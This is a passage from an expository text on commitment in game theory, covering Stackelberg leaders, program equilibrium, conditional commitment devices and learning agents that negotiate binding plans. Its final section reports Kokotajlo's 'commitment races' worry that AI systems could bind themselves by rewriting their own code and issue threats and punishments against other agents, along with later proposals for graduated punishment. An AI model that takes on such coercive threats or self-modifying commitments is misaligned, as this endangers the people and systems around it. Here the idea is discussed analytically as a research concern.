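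But there is also a bad equilibrium, in which workers expect the firm to reject graduates. Nobody attends, so the firm never meets a graduate and its rule for them does not lower its payoff. It hires 3/5 of all workers regardless of type and gets 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is less than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. If the firm commits to both halves of its rule, this equilibrium disappears.

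More generally, an agent may commit to a set of permitted rules and then choose one of them at the same time as the other agents choose their rules. The survival result extends to this case. If the permitted set shrinks, every equilibrium in which the agent's rule is still permitted remains an equilibrium, because the agent has fewer ways to deviate. New equilibria may appear for the same reason.

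In the two-action game, suppose the leader can promise only that it will play T at most half the time. T is always the better action for the leader, so it plays T exactly half the time. The follower expects this and plays R, and the leader gets 3.5, as if it had committed to exactly one half. A promise to play T at least half the time would achieve nothing, because the leader would then play T every time and get 2.

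The permitted set can also leave the game with no equilibrium. This happens in matching pennies if the leader promises not to randomise but doesn't reveal which side it will show. The follower would respond to either side by showing the other, and the leader would then want to switch.

### How much a partial commitment is worth

Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, ask what a leader can gain or lose from such restrictions. The leader and follower each choose a number from an interval, such as a quantity to produce. The leader starts with a list of sets that together cover its possible actions. It publicly picks one set, and then both players choose their actions simultaneously, with the leader confined to that set.

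If the sets are intervals that don't overlap, the leader's payoff lies between its lowest payoff in an equilibrium without commitment (a Cournot equilibrium) and its Stackelberg payoff. The lower bound is easiest to see if there is only one Cournot equilibrium. The leader can pick the interval that contains its Cournot action, and the two players will then play that equilibrium.

In the market where the price is 12 minus total output, these bounds are 16 and 18. A leader that commits to an output q earns q(12 − q)/2, which is at least 16 when q is between 4 and 8. A leader with non-overlapping intervals will produce only outputs in this range. For example, suppose the leader can build a large plant, which commits it to producing at least 8, or a small one, which commits it to less. With the large plant, it produces exactly 8 and earns 16, the same as in the Cournot equilibrium that follows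 if it builds the small one.

| | No commitment | Commitment to exactly 6 | Commitment to at least 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's output | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Follower's output | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Leader's profit | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Follower's profit | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Total | 64 | 67.5 | 70 |

Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay above the price. Consumer surplus and total welfare are both highest with the two plants. Bizzotto and colleagues find that, in their family of markets, some partial commitment is always best for consumers and for total welfare. The leader would rather be able to commit to exactly 6.

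The lower bound can fail if the intervals overlap. In one of the paper's examples, two firms choose locations between 0 and 1 and want to be close together. Without commitment, both may settle at 0, at 1/2 or at 1, and the leader gets 0.5 in each case. Suppose the leader must promise either not to go above 3/4 or not to go below 1/4. If it makes the first promise, the follower may go to 1, expecting the leader to come as close as it can. The leader then goes to 3/4 and gets about 0.34. If it makes the second, the follower may go to 0 and the leader to 1/4, with the same payoff. The leader may therefore do worse than in every equilibrium without commitment, whichever promise it makes.

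Gaps in a set can have the same effect. Suppose that the price is 4 minus total output, and that a firm producing q has a unit cost of 3 − 0.4q, so that larger firms are more efficient. In the only Cournot equilibrium, each firm produces 5/11 and earns 0.124. The leader has to pick one of two sets:

- **A small positive output**, above 0 and no more than 5/18.
- **All or nothing**, meaning either 0 or more than 5/18.

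If the leader picks the second set, the follower may expect the leader to produce nothing and therefore produce 5/6 itself. Any output above 5/18 would then lose the leader money, so the leader does produce nothing. To avoid this, the leader picks the first set, produces 5/18 and earns 0.064, about half its Cournot profit. The follower earns 0.217.

This outcome depends on pessimistic expectations, because the all-or-nothing set also allows the Cournot equilibrium. If the players always play the leader's best equilibrium once it has picked a set, the lower bound holds for any list of sets. Bizzotto and colleagues show that a weaker requirement, that the follower assume the leader chose its set for a sensible reason, is not enough to guarantee the bound. They also show that adding sets to the list never makes the leader worse off, but splitting existing sets into smaller ones can.

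The bounds assume a single follower, actions from an interval, and payoffs that are strictly concave in a player's own action. Most MAIDs have finitely many actions and payoffs that are linear in the probabilities, so one has to check each diagram separately. The firm that promised to hire 3/5 of non-graduates could end up with 0.1 partly because it could not choose a different probability. Given the choice, it could promise to hire every non-graduate. Nobody would then attend, and the firm would get 0.5, as in any Nash equilibrium.

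### When followers gain and when they lose

A commitment affects a single follower in two steps. The leader's rule changes, which may help or hurt the follower. Then the follower adapts, which can only help, since it could have kept its old response. The payoffs after each step show which one matters more:

| Commitment | Follower's payoff without it | If the follower doesn't know of it | If the follower knows |
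| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays B in the two-action game | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Leader plays T with probability 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Leader produces 6 when the price is 12 minus output | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Bob calls the doctor every year | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Firm hires graduates and 3/5 of others | 5 | 3 | 3.5 |

(The last row starts from the equilibrium in which no worker attends university.)

The first row is the only one where adapting more than makes up for the change of rule. In the two-action game, a follower who knows p gets the larger of p and 2(1 − p). This is more than the 1 it gets without commitment whenever p is below 1/2. The leader also gains in that range, so the two players' interests conflict only over how far to raise p. The leader prefers to raise it to 2/3, where the follower's payoff is lowest.

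Optimal commitments often leave the follower indifferent between two responses, because if the follower strictly preferred one, the leader could usually shift its rule a little further in its own favour. The follower still gets at least what it can guarantee itself against any rule, so a commitment can't hurt it if it was getting no more than that before. The firm in the job market can guarantee itself 0.5 by hiring everyone, and it gets exactly that in every Nash equilibrium, so no commitment by the worker can hurt it. It could even gain, since it would get 1.5 if the worker committed to attending only when hard-working. Similarly, Bob in the signalling game can guarantee himself 6 by always rejecting Alice, so her commitment doesn't hurt him.

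In a market, the follower does better when the leader produces less. Bizzotto and colleagues work out which list of sets a follower would choose for the leader. When the price is 12 minus total output and production is free, the follower cannot do better than denying the leader any commitment. With the falling unit costs of the earlier example, it would choose exactly the two sets described there, because they lower the leader's output to 5/18.

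With several followers, adapting to the leader's new rule can hurt them, because each also faces the others' new responses. Suppose two followers cooperate under the old rule, and each gets 3. A new rule would give each 4 if they kept cooperating. But it also gives 5 to a follower who defects alone, leaving the other with 0, and 1 to each if both defect. Defecting is now better whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If neither had known of the commitment, both would have kept cooperating and got 4.

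## 2004 to 2026: when several agents commit

If every agent commits, any policy profile counts as a commitment equilibrium. To predict what several committing agents will do, one has to model how they choose their commitments and what each knows of the others' at the time. For two agents there are three main cases, which differ in the mechanised graph:

| How the agents commit | Arrows between their rule nodes | What settles each rule |
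| --- | --- | --- |
| at the same time, unseen | both ways | a best response to the rule the agent expects |
| in turn | from the earlier rule to the later one | the first agent anticipates the second's response |
| conditionally on each other | both ways | an instruction that refers to the other agent's rule |

### Committing at the same time

If all agents commit at once and in secret, the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of the original MAID. These include equilibria that rest on empty threats, such as the incumbent's threat to fight in the entry game, because a committed agent would carry out its threat.

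In the game of Chicken, such commitments can collide. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The mobilisation game has the same structure, so its payoffs will do here:

| | Swerve | Straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has committed to driving straight. The other driver then swerves, and the committed driver gets a payoff of 4. But if both throw away their wheels before either looks up, they crash. A guaranteed crash is not a Nash equilibrium, but it happens if each driver wrongly expects the other to see the commitment and swerve. Crashes also happen by chance in the equilibrium where each driver randomly swerves half the time. A quarter of encounters then end in a crash, and each driver's expected payoff is 2.

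*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) shows how commitments can conflict in a game much like the two-action game. Without commitment, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 3. If the row player commits to its worse action, it gets 2 and the column player gets 1. The column player can prevent this by committing to the action it plays without commitment. If each player commits without knowing that the other has, both get 0.

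### Committing in turn

Agents can avoid such accidents if they commit in turn and see the earlier commitments, but then the order matters. In Chicken, the first driver to commit gets 4 and the second gets 1. In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, a player who commits to an action first is sure to lose.

Harrenstein and colleagues find that going first is safer if a commitment can depend on what the other player does. In one of their games, Alice chooses the row and Bob the column:

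| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment they play (Top, Left), and Bob gets 2. He can't improve on this by committing to a single action, and the best randomised commitment, Left with probability 3/4, gives him 2.5. He does better by committing to play Right if Alice plays Top and Left if she plays Bottom. Alice then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so she plays Bottom, and Bob gets 3. In a MAID, this commitment is an ordinary decision rule for a decision where Bob observes Alice's action, like the incumbent's threat to fight.

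With two players and conditional commitments of this kind, Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first is never worse than committing second. Suppose that when Bob commits first, Alice ends up playing a and Bob b. If Alice commits first instead, she can promise a in return for b and threaten the harshest possible response to anything else. The threat could fail only if Bob had another action that gave him more than this outcome whatever Alice did. But then he would have committed to that action when he went first. So Alice can get at least what she got by going second. (The proof assumes that players break ties in favour of those who committed before them.)

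The result fails with three players. One of the paper's games fits this story. Ann and Carol can meet at a park or a cinema, and nobody gets anything unless they meet. Carol gets 1 if they meet at the park and 2 if they meet at the cinema. Ann and her partner Ben each get 1 if the women meet at the cinema. If the women meet at the park, Ann and Ben each get 2 when Ben brings a picnic and 0 when he doesn't.

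Ben does better by committing last. If he commits first and Carol second, nothing he promises can change her payoffs. She commits to the cinema, Ann follows, and Ben gets 1. If Ann commits first, she commits to the park, Carol has to follow, and Ben brings the picnic and gets 2.

### Contracts that refer to other contracts

An agent that commits early may be able to make its rule depend on others' later commitments as well as their actions. Harrenstein and colleagues show that this can give the first agent more power. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, study how the first agent could use this power against everyone else. Their agents commit through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can inspect one another and that nobody can alter once they are running.

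In their model, vendors along a boardwalk sell identical ice lollies, worth 1 to a buyer who starts beside the first vendor. Each step the buyer takes multiplies the buyer's payoff by a factor d, say 0.9. Without contracts, competition from the second vendor limits the first vendor's price to 1 − d = 0.1. Suppose the first vendor deploys a contract that commits it to giving its lollies away if any other vendor charges less than 1, and to charging 1 otherwise.

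| | Without contracts | With contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First vendor's payoff | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each other vendor's payoff | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer's payoff | 0.9 | 0 |

A vendor that undercuts the price of 1 sells nothing, because the buyer takes the free lolly instead. The other vendors therefore neither gain nor lose by refusing to comply, so the equilibrium depends on how they break ties. If they comply, the first vendor takes everything. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first vendor could pay them a little to do so. In their intended application, the vendors are the miners who process trades on a decentralised currency exchange. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think the attack was feasible on the blockchains of 2024, partly because contracts there could use only a limited set of instructions.

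A game is Stackelberg resilient if any payoffs that contracts can produce are also the payoffs of some equilibrium without contracts, whatever order the players commit in. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows that testing for this is intractable in general but efficient for two-player games with perfect information. A game that is resilient when some number of players can commit is also resilient when fewer can. Landis and Schwartzbach also compare two escrow schemes designed for the same purpose and find that only one is resilient.

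### Rules that depend on each other

In all these cases the order of commitment prevents circularity, because each agent's rule refers only to agents that commit later. Without an order, two agents may each want a rule that depends on the other's. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two prisoners' game from before, now with slightly different sentences and each year in prison counted as −1:

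| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Without commitment, both still defect. If Alice sees Bob's action and can commit first, she can promise to cooperate exactly when he does, and both get −1. Alice could instead commit to cooperating half the time when Bob cooperates and never when he defects. Bob then gets −2 either way, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by cooperating, she gets −0.5.

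If Alice and Bob act simultaneously, neither can respond to the other's action. Each could instead try to adopt a rule that refers to the other's rule, but such rules may not determine what happens. If each player's rule is "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. If Alice's rule is to match Bob and Bob's is to do the opposite of Alice, no pair of actions satisfies both.

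A plain MAID cannot resolve this because it has no loops, so no two decisions can each be made after observing the other. A mechanised graph can have loops, but they don't help either because they represent best responses. If the agents have sufficient recall, some combination of decision rules always satisfies these, but a combination that satisfies arbitrary instructions may not exist.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution he called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing an action. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, as given in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Comparing two texts doesn't require predicting what either program will do, so there is no circularity.

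Suppose the players can choose between this program and two simpler ones:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate with a copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Always defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Cooperate with a copy | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Two copies of Tennenholtz's program form an equilibrium, because a player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most −2. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. But Tennenholtz's program never does worse than always defecting, and it does better against a copy of itself, so trembling-hand perfection leaves only the cooperative equilibrium in this table.

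One can draw this game as a MAID by adding a decision node for each player's choice of program and turning the two actions into chance nodes that depend on both programs. The graph has no loops, and the MAID's Nash equilibria are the program equilibria. The modeller has to supply the tables for the action nodes, which specify what every pair of programs does, because the original diagram does not contain this information.

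Tennenholtz's program is brittle. If Bob's program differs by a single space, Alice's will defect. Comparing what the programs do instead of their text does not work in general, because no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave alike.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after about 1/ε steps on average, and both cooperate. An opponent that cooperates with probability q against this program gets

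−2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

This rises with q if ε is below 1/2, so full cooperation is the best response, however the opponent's programmer writes the code.

### The commitment folk theorem

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet showed how much conditional commitments can achieve in general. Their commitment folk theorem concerns games with two players, who submit devices that choose actions depending on each other's device. A pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

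- It is feasible, meaning that the players could get it on average by randomising jointly over the outcomes of the game.
- It is individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least its minimax value. This is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it when it best responds to the other's rule.

To see why, pick a joint distribution over actions that gives the target payoffs. Each player submits a device that plays its part in this distribution if the other has submitted the matching device. If not, the device plays the rule that holds the other player to its minimax value. Deviating therefore gives a player at most its minimax value, which is no more than the target. (In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version of the construction, the devices coordinate through a shared random signal.)

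A player who may decline to commit gets at least its minimax value in every equilibrium. If it declines, the other player's device can respond to the refusal but not to the action the player then chooses, so the player can best respond to whatever the device does. If the device could also condition on that action, the other player could win matching pennies every time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax value is −2, so commitment expands the set of equilibrium payoffs from the single point (−2, −2) to a region with corners at (−2, −2), (−1, −1), (−0.5, −2) and (−2, −0.5). The last two result from greedy commitments like Alice's. In Chicken, the minimax value is 1, so both drivers swerving becomes an equilibrium outcome with commitment.

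The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes the players will reach. DiGiovanni and Clifton also report Peters and Szentes's 2012 argument that devices like these are not robust because they cooperate only with the exact devices in the equilibrium.

### Commitment with private information

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theorem to players with private information, building on a 2013 version by Françoise Forges. In Forges' version, players cannot prove what they know, so an equilibrium must also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player can gain by misreporting their information. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this requirement by letting devices reveal verified information only to certain other devices.

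They adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 2 is either weak or strong, and only it knows which. In an illustrative version, Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong, and war costs each side 0.1, so it rejects any offer below 0.2 if weak and below 0.6 if strong. If Country 1 thinks that Country 2 is strong with probability ¼, it offers 0.2, which a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one rejects, leading to war. Country 1's expected payoff is ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.65, compared with 0.4 if it offered 0.6, which either type would accept.

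A strong Country 2 could invite inspectors to verify its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Suppose Country 1 would then attack the weak point, reducing Country 2's payoff by another 0.3. A strong Country 2 that accepted an offer of 0.6 after the inspection would end up with 0.3, so it refuses inspection and fights.

With conditional disclosure, Country 2's device admits inspectors only if Country 1's device will leave the weak point alone and offer a strong country 0.7. Both countries gain 0.1 compared with war. A weak country cannot claim the higher offer, because the inspectors would find it weak.

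DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, in general, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational given what each player knows at the start. The devices share private information with matching devices but withhold it from a deviator, who might otherwise use it to escape the full punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's approach to build programs that achieve approximately the same equilibria. They present the result as an upper limit on cooperation between highly transparent agents, and say that the systems of the time lacked such abilities.

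### Giving up options and promising payments

Simpler commitments, which do not refer to one another, can also lead to cooperation. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) studies games in which players first rule out some of their own strategies and then play the game that remains. This does not help in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because if Alice rules out defecting, Bob still defects and she gets −3.

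Renou shows that this kind of commitment can lead to efficient outcomes when the game has a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the prisoners play twice. Each commits in advance to cooperate in the second round if the other cooperated in the first, and to defect otherwise, but remains free to choose in the first round. Cooperating in the first round is then better whatever the other does, so both prisoners cooperate throughout and each gets −2 in total, instead of the −4 each would get without commitment.

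Neither player gains by refusing to commit. If Alice refuses, Bob knows that she will defect in the second round anyway, so he defects in the first, and the best she can get is −3. In MAID terms, both players have committed at their second decisions, and mutual cooperation at the first is the Nash equilibrium of the remaining diagram.

Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009), in *Bilateral commitment*, let players give up options over more rounds before play begins. They find that the extra rounds do not change which outcomes the players can reach. In some games, the players can reach outcomes that are better than every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

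Promised payments can bring about cooperation even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In this example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. If Alice promises to pay Bob 1 for cooperating, or slightly more to avoid a tie, he cooperates and she is about 1 better off. This is true whatever Bob promises, so both make the promise, both cooperate, and the payments cancel out.

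The result is less efficient if only Alice can commit, and she can commit to both an action and a payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld calculate the smallest payment that induces a given response, which is the amount the follower would otherwise gain by switching to its best action. In this game that payment is 1 whatever Alice does, so she commits to defecting and pays Bob 1 to cooperate. She gets −1 and he gets −2, for a total of −3, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation.

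Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let each player make commitments to later players. When three players commit in turn, finding the best deterministic commitments takes polynomial time, but finding the best randomised ones is NP-hard.

### Markov commitment games

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests whether learning agents can discover useful commitments for themselves. In a Markov commitment game, the agents repeat the scheme described earlier at every step. Each agent proposes its own part of a joint plan, which binds them only if all accept it. If anyone rejects the plan, all act freely. Because proposals come before acceptances, one can draw a single step as a MAID without loops.

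In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can propose cooperation, accept only if the other has proposed it too, and defect if there is no agreement. This is an equilibrium because a player who proposes defection or rejects the plan gets at most −2. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

The paper's learning method, differentiable commitment learning, adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its own expected reward. It takes into account how the agent's proposals affect the others' acceptances. A variant penalises proposals that leave any agent worse off than acting freely. The experiments compared the method with four alternatives, averaging each learning curve over 10 random seeds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the results were:

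| Method | Behaviour learned |
| --- | --- |
| Differentiable commitment learning | mutual cooperation, total payoff −2 |
| Mediator that maximises the total payoff | second-best performance |
| The same mediator with added constraints | settled on neither cooperation nor defection |
| Agents that agree on payments | mutual defection |
| Independent learners | mutual defection |

In a second game, two agents start at opposite ends of a line and move for 16 steps. At every step, an agent's reward is its distance from its own starting point minus twice the other agent's distance from its starting point. Each agent gains by advancing, but both do better if both stay put. The agents that could commit learned to stay put and got 0, while the alternatives did not learn this.

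In a third game, an agent that plays its dominant action when the other doesn't gets 2, and the other gets -1. Otherwise both get 0. No single-step plan can benefit both agents, but when the researchers allowed commitments over several steps, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step. In a public goods game with 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, the variant with the penalty reached agreement more than 99% of the time.

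These comparisons partly test the commitment device rather than the learning method. The independent learners had no way to commit, and the paper attributes the payment method's failure partly to the lack of contracts designed for the game. The environment also enforced every agreement, so the agents never had to judge whether a commitment was credible.

### Racing to commit

An agent that gains by committing before others may commit before it has thought carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo described this worry about advanced AI systems in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*. In his account, an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will make a threat if the victim is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat itself. Two such agents therefore each want to commit before learning of the other's commitment.

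The option to commit early can make both drivers in Chicken worse off. Suppose each can either throw away the steering wheel early, without knowing whether the other is doing so, or wait and see what the other does. If only one driver commits, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash and get 0. If both wait, they randomise as before and expect 2 each. When the other driver commits with probability c, committing is worth 4(1 − c) and waiting is worth c + 2(1 − c). These are equal at c = 2/3, where each driver expects 4/3, less than the 2 each expects when both wait.

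| | No early commitment | Early commitment possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a crash | 25% | 47% |
| Each driver's expected payoff | 2 | 4/3 |

(There are also equilibria in which one driver always commits and the other always waits, but the drivers would need some way to settle who does which.)

Kokotajlo's example involves two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each side's gain proportional to the most it could get. Suppose the first system can gain any x up to 10, leaving the second with 10 − x/2. The Nash solution is (10, 5), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (6.7, 6.7). If the first insists on 10 and the second on 6.7, no agreement satisfies both,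 and each is committed to punishing the other.

One objection is that capable systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing before the others, so they may commit while still too ignorant to foresee it. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answered that an AI system could bind itself by changing its own code, that its threats would be more credible, and that concern for its reputation might restrain it less. He was not certain the problem was serious.

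Conditional commitments could prevent the collision if each system made its demands depend on the other's. But devices that recognise only exact copies of themselves would fail here too, because the two systems define fairness differently.

A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit, because each only has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, and it can put off looking. To limit the damage if their demands conflict, the post proposes graduated punishment. In its example, two agents share a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%.

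This works well only when the demands add up to little more than 100%. If both agents demand a% and leave (100 − a)% for the other, each ends up with (200 − 3a)%. At 55% each gets 35%, at 60% each gets 20%, and at two-thirds neither gets anything.

The post's author later found what might be a fatal flaw in the claim that there is no hurry. An agent could do no worse, and sometimes better, by yielding to opponents that had committed without considering whether it would yield. But if agents make this exception, they give others a reason to commit without thinking. A commenter suggested refusing unfair demands to punish the earlier decision to make them, which would discourage such commitments. The author thought this might work but was unsure how a simpler agent could anticipate the refusal. The author now claims only that graduated punishment keeps a small conflict from becoming a disaster.
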